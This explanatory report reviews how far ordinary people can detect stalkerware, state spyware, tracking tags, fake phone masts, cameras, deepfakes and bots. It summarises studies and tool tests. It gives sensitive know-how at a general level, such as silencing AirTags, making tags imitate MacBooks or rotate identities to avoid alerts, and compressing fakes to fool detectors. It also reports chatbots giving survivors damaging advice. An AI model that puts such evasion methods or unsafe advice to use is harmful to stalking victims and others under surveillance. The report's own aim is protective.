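The technologists learned more from the conversations and manual inspections. Fourteen survivors used passwords that their abuser knew or could guess. Twelve had accounts that listed a device they didn't recognise or that belonged to the abuser. Four were on a phone plan that the abuser shared or paid for, which could show the abuser the survivor's location and call history. The technologists found possible spyware in only three cases, two of which involved browser extensions on laptops.

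Almost all of these survivors had already left their abuser, and many had replaced or reset their devices, which usually removes spyware. Stalkerware may be more common among people who still live with an abuser. The technologists also usually couldn't prove that a weakness they found was how the abuser had got in. Even so, their results show why a clean scan is weak evidence that nobody is watching. Scanning a phone can't detect an ex-partner who reads its owner's email on his own computer, or some iPhone stalkerware, which collects data from the phone's online backups. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Stalkerware detection, removal and prevention* therefore advises people to check whether someone else has switched on iCloud backup. It also tells them to trust their instincts, because the most common sign of monitoring is that the abuser knows too much.

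The technologists found no problem for 21 of the 44 people. Most of these 21 were visibly relieved, but two were still convinced that something was wrong, and further research found no explanation.

### When an alert is dangerous

Finding stalkerware can put the victim in danger. If the software can capture the screen or read notifications, the abuser may see the scanner's alert. If the victim deletes the software, the abuser stops receiving data and may guess why. Jadhav and colleagues cite research which found that stalkers may escalate when their methods fail. The abuser may also force the victim to reinstall the software. Deleting it also destroys evidence the police might need.

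The Coalition therefore advises people to remove stalkerware only if they believe it is safe. They should first make a safety plan with a survivor organisation, on a device the abuser has never handled. When they are ready, a new phone is the surest remedy, and a factory reset is almost as effective.

Few scanners help people decide what to do about stalkerware. In its 2025 test, AV-Comparatives found that only a few products called the app stalkerware or explained that it could spy on the user. Most showed a general message such as "Threat detected", which gives the user no reason to suspect someone they know. Most also recommended immediate removal, and only Kaspersky warned about the possible consequences. None deleted the app without asking. AV-Comparatives considers automatic removal inappropriate, although AV-TEST's 2021 report counted it in a product's favour.

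The Coalition also wants scanners to send alerts through a more secure channel, such as email, which none of the 13 products did. Email would keep the alert off the phone's screen if the victim doesn't open it there. But the New York consultations suggest that some abusers would read the email too.

People who search online for help may get advice that makes things worse. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 2,797 questions from victims' posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. The answers came from web pages that Google returned, other Reddit users, and five chatbots, two of them built for survivors. In the sample they checked by hand, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot answers contained damaging guidance. Changing a password or resetting a phone, normally sound advice after a hack, can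 alert the abuser. HopeChat, one of the two chatbots built for survivors, did worse than the general-purpose chatbots on several measures.

The questions covered many kinds of abuse, including harassment on social media, so these percentages don't apply specifically to advice about stalkerware.

### Government spyware

Companies also sell spyware to governments, which have used it against journalists, activists and politicians. The best known is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can infect a phone remotely through flaws the phone's maker doesn't know about, sometimes without the target tapping anything. An ordinary security app is unlikely to find it, especially on an iPhone, where Apple prevents apps from inspecting one another. The evidence has to come from the phone maker's investigations or from records copied off the phone.

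Since 2021, Apple has sent threat notifications to people in more than 150 countries whom it believes such spyware has targeted. The warning appears when they sign in to their Apple account on the web, and Apple also sends it by email and iMessage. Apple describes these warnings as high-confidence but not certain. Recipients can't check the evidence, which Apple withholds because it could help attackers avoid detection. A notification doesn't prove that an attack succeeded, and people who never receive one may still have been targeted.

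Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit, released in 2021, lets an investigator search a phone's backup for traces of known spyware, such as the web addresses it contacted. Amnesty intends it for specialists, who run it by typing commands. It can find only traces that someone has already identified, and Amnesty warns that finding none of the published traces doesn't prove a phone is free of spyware.

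iVerify, an American security company, offers something closer to an end-user tool. The user runs an app and sends the company a diagnostic file from the phone. In December 2024, iVerify reported that it had found seven Pegasus infections in 2,500 scans. The users had chosen to be scanned, and many had reason to worry, so the rate among ordinary phone owners is probably much lower. Even in this group, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced about 25 false alarms alongside the seven real cases.

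Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022, is designed to prevent infection. It turns off features that attackers often exploit, including most kinds of message attachment, which makes the phone less convenient to use. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Lockdown Mode had also warned some targets while a Pegasus attack was under way. NSO may later have found a way to avoid triggering the warning, but Citizen Lab had not seen that attack succeed against a phone in Lockdown Mode.

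Two Italian cases from 2025 show that forensic checks can confirm some spyware warnings but not all. In April, Apple notified a group of users that included Ciro Pellegrino, a journalist at the news site Fanpage. Citizen Lab examined his iPhone and another journalist's, and in June confirmed that attackers had targeted both with Graphite, spyware made by the company Paragon. Pellegrino's editor, Francesco Cancellato, had received a similar warning from WhatsApp in January. Citizen Lab also examined his Android phone but had not been able to confirm an infection by its June report. Android's logs are patchy and the phone may overwrite them, so the lack of traces did not show that WhatsApp's warning was wrong.

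## Can people detect tracking tags, cameras and other surveillance around them?

An iPhone will usually warn its owner about an ordinary AirTag hidden in their bag, but often only after several hours, when they have already carried it home. Android phones have been less reliable. To detect other kinds of surveillance, people depend on hobbyist apps, maps made by volunteers and a detector for fake phone masts whose alarms are hard to check. People can't detect when face recognition identifies them.

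### How a tag stays hidden

A tracking tag is a coin-sized Bluetooth device for finding lost keys or luggage. Apple's AirTag, on sale since 2021, relies on nearby iPhones to report its location because it has no satellite receiver. When an iPhone picks up one of the tag's short Bluetooth messages, the phone sends its own location to Apple in encrypted form, and the tag's owner can download and decrypt it. *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich, Würsching and Hollick, 2024) puts the number of iPhones in this network at close to a billion. Someone who slips a tag into another person's bag can follow them with a delay of about 15 minutes.

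Each message carries a Bluetooth address. If the address never changed, anyone with a few Bluetooth receivers around town could recognise the tag and follow its owner. But a victim's phone can detect that a tag is following them only if the same address keeps appearing.

*Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, a joint specification from Apple and Google most recently revised by Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues (2026), requires a tag to change its address every 15 minutes when it is near its owner but only every 24 hours when it is away from them. The longer interval gives a victim's phone time to notice the tag.

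Tag makers made different trade-offs. Heinrich and his colleagues found that Tile's tags never changed their address, so a stranger could recognise the same tag for years. Samsung's tags changed address every 15 minutes until they had been away from their owner for more than eight hours, which is long enough to follow someone through a working day.

Harry Eldridge and colleagues have proposed a way to protect both people. According to *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), it would let a tag change its identity every 60 seconds by using secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that only someone who collects enough of them can recover it. A phone that stays near the tag could collect enough pieces to recognise it, but a passer-by's phone could not. Researchers still need to find out how well this works when many tags are nearby.

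### AirGuard and the shared standard

At first only Apple devices warned people about AirTags. In December 2021 Apple released an Android app, Tracker Detect, but it searched only when the user started a scan, so it was little help to people who didn't suspect they were being tracked. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt had already released AirGuard, a free Android app that scans in the background.

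Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022) worked out how the iPhone detected tracking tags in iOS 15.2 so that they could build on Apple's method in their app, AirGuard. By default, the iPhone marked a tag as suspicious once it had travelled with the user for 10 minutes and 840 metres. It then held back the alert, often until the user got home. AirGuard sent its alert as soon as it had seen a tag three times over at least 30 minutes and 400 metres.

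The researchers carried tags in a coat pocket and a backpack, and fixed others to a car.

| Where the AirTag was | Time until iPhone alert | Time until AirGuard alert |
|---|---|---|
| Coat pocket | 1 h 45 min | 35 min |
| Backpack | 4 h 14 min | 31 min |
| Car | No alert | 4 h 18 min |

The car test had two half-hour drives, separated by three and a half hours of parking, and AirGuard sent its alert during the second drive. The iPhone missed the tag, and the researchers suspect this was because its general check used only the last 15 minutes of broadcasts. These were single trips, so the exact times matter less than the pattern.

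Alerting early also led to more false alarms. Over six weeks, AirGuard sent 2,494 alerts to 1,325 of the users who had agreed to share data. Users marked only 97 alerts (4%) as false, but the real share was probably much higher. About 71% of the alerts came from the group that includes iPhones and MacBooks, which broadcast messages similar to those of tracking tags when they lose their internet connection. Stalkers are unlikely to use a laptop as a hidden tracker, so the researchers concluded that most of these alerts were false.

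A later version of AirGuard alerts the user only after it has detected a tag in three separate places over at least an hour. It can still give false alerts on a plane, where a passenger's phone in flight mode loses contact with the tag in their luggage, and the tag then appears to be following everyone nearby. In 2024 Heinrich and colleagues reported over 200,000 active installations and about 1,400 alerts a day. Nobody knows how many of those alerts involved stalking. The iPhone version can't search for AirTags in the background, because Apple doesn't allow it.

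Google added AirTag alerts to Android in August 2023. According to *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025), Apple and Google introduced alerts based on their joint specification in May 2024, for iOS 17.5 and later and Android 6.0 and later. The specification requires a small tag to broadcast at least every four seconds in a format that both kinds of phone recognise. The broadcast also shows whether the tag's owner is nearby, so that a phone doesn't send an alert about a tag on the keys of a friend who is with you.

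A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is trying to turn this into a formal standard, but progress has been slow. In spring 2026, IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)* listed two of the group's three drafts as expired. The third, the threat model by Delano and colleagues, describes the protocol as still under development in August 2026.

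### How late the alerts come

Gerhardt, Fassl and Krombholz (2024) tested the built-in alerts in *Will our Colleagues Detect the AirTag?* by giving AirTags to 50 employees of their German research institute. Participants kept the tag with them for two days or until their phone warned them. All 25 iPhones gave an alert, after a median of 4 hours, though one took 24 hours. Only 14 of the 25 Android phones gave an alert. Those 14 took a median of 4 hours 30 minutes, but the average was nearly 12 hours because some alerts came very late.

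Most of the alerts arrived after the participant got home, by which time a stalker would already know the victim's address. Apple designed this delay to avoid false alarms about tags that people pass on a bus or in an office.

The phones in this test ran software from before the joint launch in May 2024, so the Android figure may be out of date. *AirCatch* (Mishra, Noubir and colleagues, 2026) tested a phone running Android 16 and an iPad running the much older iPadOS 16.2. When the devices could detect a tag, their built-in alerts took at least 30 minutes and sometimes over an hour. AirGuard was consistently faster. Neither device's built-in alerts detected Samsung's or Tile's tags.

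Ordinary users probably do worse than participants in such tests. Gerhardt and his colleagues checked everyone's settings first and found that many would otherwise have received no alert because they had turned off Bluetooth, location services or notifications for unrelated reasons.

Some people also don't understand the alert. *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, by Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues (2025), reports a second experiment in which 19 people carried a disguised AirTag, believing they were in a study of activity tracking. Many ignored the warning entirely. It reads "AirTag Found Moving With You" and adds that the owner can see the tag's location, but doesn't mention stalking. In *The Hidden Cost of Location Tracking*, Gerhardt and Fassl (2025) describe one participant who spoke of switching off their phone for protection, which would leave the tag working. When the researchers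 asked participants to find an AirTag in the boot of a car, many struggled to hear its chirp.

### Altered tags and other gaps

An AirTag chirps when someone moves it after it has been away from its owner for long enough. The sound can help a victim who has no smartphone, but a stalker can remove the speaker, and by early 2022 sellers were offering silenced AirTags online. A phone can still detect a silenced tag by its broadcasts.

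A home-made tag can also avoid the phone's alerts by imitating a MacBook. Apple's network locates lost MacBooks as well as tags, but in 2022 iPhones did not warn users about MacBooks. When Heinrich and his colleagues carried such a tag, AirGuard found it on every trip and the iPhone never did. Delano and colleagues still listed this trick as a threat in 2026.

Changing the tag's identity very quickly defeats AirGuard as well. Mishra and colleagues built a tag that took a new identity every two seconds, so detectors registered it as a stream of different devices that each appeared once. Apple's network still reported locations for most of these identities, so the tag remained useful for stalking.

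The same researchers' detector, AirCatch, relies on small imperfections in the parts of a tag's radio. These imperfections make the radio transmit slightly above or below its intended frequency, by a fairly stable amount that the tag's software doesn't normally change. AirCatch groups messages with similar frequency errors and scores a group higher when it contains many identities and its errors lie close together. It raises an alarm if high-scoring groups persist for at least 40 minutes. The phone's Bluetooth chip can't supply these measurements, so the user has to plug in a receiver that costs about $10 to build.

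In tests on three commutes, AirCatch detected every fast-changing tracker, including some that transmitted only once a minute. It gave no false alarms on those journeys or during three hours at an airport. But the researchers chose the alarm threshold using these same recordings. A slightly lower threshold caused a false alarm at the airport, and a slightly higher one missed trackers in the car. The recordings also total less than eight hours, which is too short to show how often someone carrying the receiver every day would get a false alarm. A more skilled stalker could also vary the tag's frequency to try to evade detection.

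Some tracking doesn't involve an unfamiliar tag. A GPS tracker can find its position by satellite and may not send a Bluetooth signal that a phone would recognise. An abuser who knows the victim's password can also follow the victim's own tag, and the victim's phone won't give a warning because the tag is registered to the victim.

*A Relay a Day Keeps the AirTag Away* (Gegenhuber, Liadveikin and colleagues, 2026) explores whether victims could instead protect themselves by misleading a stalker about where they are. The researchers rebroadcast a tag's messages somewhere else, so that iPhones there report false locations to the tag's owner. Apple can't filter these out by checking the reports, because the encryption that protects owners also hides the contents from Apple. A thief could use the same method to stop an owner from finding stolen property.

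### Fake phone masts

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it. Police, spies and scammers use these devices to identify or locate phones, and some models can intercept communications. EFF's *Meet Rayhunter* (March 2025) announced a free software detector that runs on a cheap mobile hotspot, a pocket device that connects to the phone network.

Rayhunter reads the control messages between the hotspot and the mast. It looks for suspicious ones, such as an order to switch to the insecure 2G network or an unusual request for the SIM card's permanent identity number. If it finds one, a coloured line on the hotspot's screen changes.

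EFF says most of its confidence in Rayhunter comes from testing it against a commercial cell-site simulator. Results from everyday use are harder to interpret because genuine phone masts sometimes send unusual messages too. The possible causes of an alarm vary so much that EFF's manual gives no universal advice on how to respond to one.

Users also have little chance of confirming an alarm, because police departments resist releasing records of when they used a simulator and manufacturers won't explain how the devices work. Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate Rayhunter's detection rate or false positive rate in everyday use. More than a year after the launch, EFF (2026) wrote that very little was known about where and how people use simulators. EFF hopes the recordings Rayhunter users collect will help show this, so the tool may be more useful for research than for telling one person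 whether to turn off their phone.

### Cameras on roads and faces

Automated licence-plate readers are roadside cameras that record each passing car's number plate, time and place. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, doesn't publish a list of its cameras. So Will Freeman, an activist in Colorado, started DeFlock, a website where volunteers report them. 404 Media reported that the site stores the locations in OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit.

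Volunteers find license plate readers by sight and add them to DeFlock's map. The map had over 76,000 readers in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) puts the count at 133,607 by 20 August, about 82% of them Flock's. The increase includes older cameras that volunteers had only just found, so it doesn't show how many were new. The map is probably still incomplete, so a road with no marked cameras may have some. Volunteers can also mistake another camera for a plate reader, or leave one on the map after its removal.

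Drivers can use the map to choose a different route, and residents can use it to argue that their town should remove the cameras. Michigan Public counted at least 30 localities that had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts since the start of 2025. The map was one part of a wider campaign, so its effect on those decisions is hard to isolate. Flock sent Freeman a cease-and-desist letter in early 2025, but the site stayed up.

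The map can't show who searches the cameras' records. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents of misuse, including romantic stalking and wrongful stops. A victim could have known where every camera in town was without learning that someone was looking up their car.

Smart glasses are harder to notice than a camera on a pole, but they emit a radio signal. An Android app called Nearby Glasses scans Bluetooth broadcasts for manufacturer codes belonging to Meta, Snap or Luxottica, which makes Ray-Bans, and alerts the user when it finds one. Its developer, Yves Jeanrenaud, created it after reading about people who used Meta's glasses to film others without consent, according to 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby*.

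The app's default range is roughly 10 to 15 metres outdoors and 3 to 10 metres indoors, according to Help Net Security's *Android app uses Bluetooth signals to detect nearby smart glasses*. A company uses the same code for many products, so a virtual reality headset from Meta can also trigger an alarm. The user can look around for a headset, but the app can't detect whether glasses are recording. It also misses glasses from companies whose codes it doesn't check. Jeanrenaud told 404 Media that the app was imperfect and that he didn't want it to make people feel "falsely secure".

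### Cloaking photos against face recognition

Face recognition can happen long after a camera takes the picture, on a computer the person photographed never sees, so an app on their phone has no signal to detect. Researchers have instead tried to make people harder to recognise.

The best-known attempt is Fawkes, a free program released in 2020. Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, called features, and treats photos with similar features as pictures of the same person. A company can build such a system by copying named photos from social media. Before posting a photo, a Fawkes user "cloaks" it by changing its pixels slightly so that its features resemble someone else's. A system that learns from the cloaked photos associates the user's name with the wrong features, so they shouldn't match the user's real face when a camera later captures it.

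Users can't know which software a company will use, so Fawkes designs the cloak to fool models that are already available, which may also fool others. *Fawkes* (2020) reports 100% success in the developers' own tests against face recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. By April 2021 people had downloaded the program 500,000 times.

*LowKey* (2021), which presents a rival cloaking tool, argues that those tests were too easy. The commercial services had to search a collection of only 50 images. The tests also counted a success whenever the system's top match was wrong, although an investigator could still find the right person by looking through the top 50 matches. The paper also says Fawkes often visibly distorted photos.

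*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), by Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, raises a more basic objection that also applies to LowKey. The user has to choose a cloak before posting the photo, but the company can choose its software years later. The user can't change the company's copy of the photo, so the cloak must fool every model the company might ever use, including models that don't exist yet.

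The researchers tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, and described two ways a company can defeat these tools. It can keep the photos and wait for better face recognition software, without knowing that anyone cloaked them. Or it can immediately run the public cloaking tool on its own photos and train a model to recognise people despite the changes.

Updating the cloaking tool doesn't solve this problem. Fawkes's developers released a major update in April 2021, but it could protect only photos that people had not yet posted. Copies that companies had already made still carried the old cloak, and the people who had posted the photos couldn't find out whether it still worked.

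## How far can an ordinary person rely on a deepfake detector?

An alarm from a deepfake detector is a reason to look for other evidence, and a clean result is even less reliable. Free detectors miss many fakes, and paid ones still do badly on video. Tools that check for hidden watermarks make far fewer mistakes, but they work only on media from companies that add them.

### What detectors look for

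Most image detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of real and fake pictures. The network learns whatever patterns separate the two groups, often a "fingerprint" that the image generator leaves in the pixels. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory accuracies of 83–100% for such networks on images and 80–90% on video.

Forensic tools look for signs of editing. Error level analysis saves a photo again as a JPEG and shows how much each part changes. A pasted-in object may change more or less than its surroundings because it has a different compression history. Clone detection searches for patches that appear twice. These tools produce coloured maps rather than a verdict, so the user has to know how to read them.

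Video offers more to check, such as whether the lips match the sound and whether the head moves naturally. Some detectors measure the faint changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat. These detectors need sharp footage. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report accuracies from 50% to 96% for methods of this kind. Voice detectors analyse either the raw sound wave or how the energy at each pitch changes over time.

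A new generator may leave none of the patterns that an AI detector has learned. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026), Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues tested the free detector DecopyAI on ten images from each of several generators. It flagged all ten from StyleGAN3 but only one from StarGAN2. All three AI detectors in the test, including DecopyAI, missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

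Detectors can also lack training on ordinary real pictures. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared real political images from social media with the real images in laboratory collections and found clear statistical differences. Laboratory collections contain many sharp portraits, while social media platforms shrink and compress what people upload.

Compressing or editing a fake can hide it from a detector. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, a test on more than 500,000 fake images, found that fewer than half of the detectors scored above 0.6 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It also found that JPEG compression could make the detectors significantly worse. In February 2024, testers writing for the Reuters Institute lowered the resolution of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama and cut off the end, and a public detector then labeled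 it "not a deepfake".

### How well people do without a tool

Most people are barely better than guessing at spotting deepfakes. *As good as chance*, by Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, too close to 50% to rule out guessing. People did best on voices, at 62%, and worst on text, at 52%. Training with feedback, help from AI and exaggerating a fake's flaws raised accuracy to about 65%.

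A newer analysis of 36 studies of still faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), reports almost the same accuracy, 56.1%, but concludes that people do beat chance. The disagreement hardly matters to someone judging a single picture. Participants were also more likely to mistake a fake face for a real one than the reverse, which favours the deceiver.

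In March 2026 the British consumer group Which? showed 514 adults three videos each, drawn from a set of two real and two fake ones. It reported that 70% failed to identify all three correctly, which is better than the 87.5% expected from guessing. The full results imply that people judged about 64% of the videos correctly, although four videos are too few to represent deepfakes in general.

Which? also sent eight fake videos to a team at Kingston University, who used several detection tools and found only three to be conclusively fake. Another expert had time to check three of the eight and judged all three fake, but the Kingston team had identified those three as real. An ordinary person who tries two detectors may also get contradictory results and have no way to tell which is right.

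### Tests on fakes from real life

TrueMedia.org, an American non-profit, ran a free website where people could submit suspicious media. The site opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public that September. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from these submissions and from posts that X users had flagged. The test contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI. They left out anything they couldn't settle, so the test probably lacks some of the hardest cases.

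Nine open-source detectors that each handle one type of media had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the datasets from their original publications. On the new material they scored between 0.43 and 0.63, and several were no better than guessing.

Out-of-date training explains much of this drop. After retraining on 60% of the new material, the three audio detectors reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.92 on the rest. The best video detector improved from 0.63 to 0.82, but most image detectors gained little. The retraining and test material both dated from 2024, so these results don't show that the retrained detectors would catch fakes from later generators. Even after retraining, the audio detectors missed many more fakes when music played in the background, and adding music is a common trick.

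Commercial detectors did better, and the best reached an accuracy of 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. When the best image detector flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. More than half of the test images were fake, so a smaller share of its alarms would be correct in an ordinary social media feed, where fakes are rarer.

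Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political media that had circulated between 2018 and September 2025, mostly in the United States. Ten professional labellers judged 232 images and 173 videos, and specialists in political deepfakes reviewed the doubtful cases. The researchers then ran the detectors without adjusting them, as an ordinary user would.

Nine commercial tools were between 49% and 94% accurate on the test images. But most of the images were fake, so a program that labeled every image fake would have scored about 86%, and only four of the nine tools beat that. Labeling every video fake would have scored about 82%, while the best of three commercial tools scored 77%. Hive Moderation, one of the three, labeled two thirds of the fake videos as real.

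The most accurate image tool, Reality Defender, missed 5.5% of the fakes. Its published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged 4 of 32 real images, a false positive rate of 12.5%. At that rate, 88% of its alarms would be right if half the images a person checked were fake, but only 7% if 1 in 100 were. Thirty-two images are too few to measure the rate precisely, and people had already accused many of them of being fake, so they may have been unusually hard to classify. Still, such a tool is much more useful for checking one suspicious picture than for scanning everything in a feed.

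The researchers also asked general-purpose AI models for the probability that each item was AI-generated. GPT-5, then the model behind ChatGPT, had an AUROC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on video, where it ranked real and fake items better than any of the three dedicated tools. But when the researchers counted only scores above 50% as "fake", 37% of the fake videos were misclassified as real. A different threshold might have worked better, but a user can't find it without videos already known to be real or fake.

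Rettinger and colleagues tested six free tools that anyone can use online. Three are AI classifiers, which return a verdict and a confidence score. They judged 150 images, 90 of them fake. One professional investigator with law enforcement experience judged the same images beforehand, without knowing the answers and using only zoom.

| Who or what judged the 150 images | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
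|---|---|---|
| FaceOnLive | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | 48% | 7% |
| Investigator | 94% | 7% |

If half of the images someone checks are fake, about a quarter of those that FaceOnLive labels real would still be fakes. Classifiers often gave high confidence scores even when they missed a fake, so the scores don't solve this problem.

The investigators used the other three tools, which were forensic, on a different set of 100 images. They caught 83–87% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 30–62% of the real images. In one case, InVID & WeVerify marked a genuine photo as suspicious because of a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background. An untrained user will probably do no better with these tools than the professionals did.

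The 94% score comes from one investigator, and several of the generators in the test are years old. Ordinary people score close to 55% in pooled results, so the comparison doesn't give untrained users a reason to trust their own eyes. The investigator and a classifier were right 97% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83–89% of cases, usually by spotting a fake that the classifier had missed. In a later summary, Rettinger and colleagues call the tools useful for a first check but not as evidence on their own.

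Free detectors also need funding to stay current. TrueMedia.org relied on a donor and on models from commercial partners. Running those models was so expensive that Chandra and colleagues could test only the best three for each type of media on their whole dataset. The service closed in January 2025, after the American election, and published its code for others to use, but old code is a poor substitute for a maintained service. Some of the worst results in the test by Lin and colleagues came from detectors built for an American government research programme that had ended, including one that classified all but one of the fake images as real.

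### Marks added at the source

Content Credentials are the main kind of signed provenance data. The camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, adds a record of how it made or changed the file, and signs both with a secret key. A checker can then confirm who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the file since. According to the design site rgb.ir, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, runs a public web page where anyone can inspect a file's credentials. The record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot loses it.

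A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies in ways that people can't notice but matching software can read. Google limited its SynthID Detector website to selected testers for over a year, then opened it to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

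Google's SynthID Detector site reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Apple will follow. The site shows whether it found a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments contain one. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, adds that the site limits daily use and keeps a digital fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

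Google hasn't published error rates for the website. Rijo cites a 2025 paper in which DeepMind researchers tested a version of the image watermark meant for partner companies. Even after the most damaging changes they tried, the detector found 99.72% of the watermarks, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, if 1 image in 100 had a watermark, about 91% of the images the detector flagged would have one. The figures come from the watermark's developer, and an attacker may find changes that the researchers didn't try.

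A detected mark is strong evidence that someone used an AI tool on the file, but it doesn't show that the content is deceptive. The same mark can appear whether AI generated the whole picture or only removed a passer-by from a genuine one. A dishonest person could make a trivial AI edit to an authentic photo and then point to the mark as proof that the photo is fake.

A missing mark proves much less. The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or didn't yet use it when the file was made. Heavy editing or compression may also have damaged the mark. Suppose someone thinks a video is as likely to be fake as real, and half of all fakes come from generators that the checker covers. Even if the checker detects every mark, a clean result lowers the chance of a fake only from 50% to 33%. A deceiver who knows about the checker will choose a generator it doesn't cover, which makes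 a clean result even weaker evidence.

Lin and colleagues warn that if platforms label marked content, users may wrongly trust everything without a label. Ordinary edits and real footage with a false caption can mislead people without AI.

### Laws that require marks

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems produce, and to let users add a visible label. An amendment postponed the law's start from January 2026.

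The same companies must offer the public a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. California is unusual in requiring this tool as well as the marks. But a person who receives a suspicious video usually doesn't know which generator to suspect, so they may have to try one company's tool after another. Shared watermarks such as SynthID reduce this problem. From January 2027, large online platforms must also show users the provenance data they find in uploaded files, so people will no longer have to check each file themselves. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add such data to what they record.

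In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has also applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, video and audio their systems produce so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Amendments agreed in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is AI-made, with lighter rules for art and satire. Article 50 doesn't itself require a free public detector.

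Neither law will stop a scammer from running a watermark-free generator on their own computer. Companies and political campaigns are easier to hold to account, but many don't tell viewers when they use AI. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 videos for the midterm elections that campaigns and other groups had made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose their use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). The true share of undisclosed videos may be higher, because researchers are more likely to overlook an AI video that has no disclosure. Some of the videos may have contained hidden marks, but a viewer would have needed a copy of the file and a reason to check it.

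### Detection by a platform

The music streaming service Deezer checks tracks itself, so listeners don't have to install or upload anything. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer has a financial reason to detect the tracks, because fraudsters typically have bots play them to collect royalties.

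Deezer has advantages over a person with a detector. It receives the file as uploaded, before anyone has re-recorded or compressed it for social media, and it can look for suspicious listening patterns. Because around half of its uploads are AI-generated, most of the files it flags will be AI-generated even if its detector is mediocre.

A false positive rate of 1% would still mislabel some 900 human-made tracks a day if people upload about as many of them as AI tracks. Listeners would lose little, but a musician whose song disappeared from recommendations could lose income. Listeners also can't check Deezer's labels without another detector, and have to trust the company to correct its errors.

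## Can people tell whether they are dealing with a bot?

People usually can't tell whether they are dealing with a bot if they can see only one account or a few short posts. Botometer, the most widely used bot detector, often misclassified people as bots. It lost its live supply of Twitter data in 2023, just as language models were making bots harder to recognise. Detectors of AI-written text have become much more accurate since then, but they can't show a user what the writer wants.

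A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Some researchers use the term only for accounts that pose as people to manipulate others, and this difference complicates the argument over Botometer.

### What Botometer measured

Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer, then called BotOrNot, in May 2014. When a user typed in the name of a Twitter account, the site fetched the account's recent tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned it. The program then computed more than 1,000 features (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016, *BotOrNot*). These included the account's age and language, and how many followers its contacts had. Others described the timing, grammar and emotional tone of its tweets, and the network of accounts it retweeted and mentioned.

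The developers fed these features into a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify the account as bot or human after a series of yes/no questions. They trained it on 15,000 bots and 16,000 human accounts from an earlier project, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95. They warned that this score probably overstated its performance because the accounts were old. The bot label was also questionable. According to Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, the earlier project had called these accounts "content polluters" and never claimed that software ran them.

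The first versions displayed the share of trees that had classified the account as a bot. Many users took a score of 80% to mean an 80% chance, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, recall. The developers switched to a scale from 0 to 5, and version 3 added a true probability, which takes the base rate into account:

chance that an account with score *s* is a bot = 0.15 × *p*(*s* | bot) / (0.15 × *p*(*s* | bot) + 0.85 × *p*(*s* | human))

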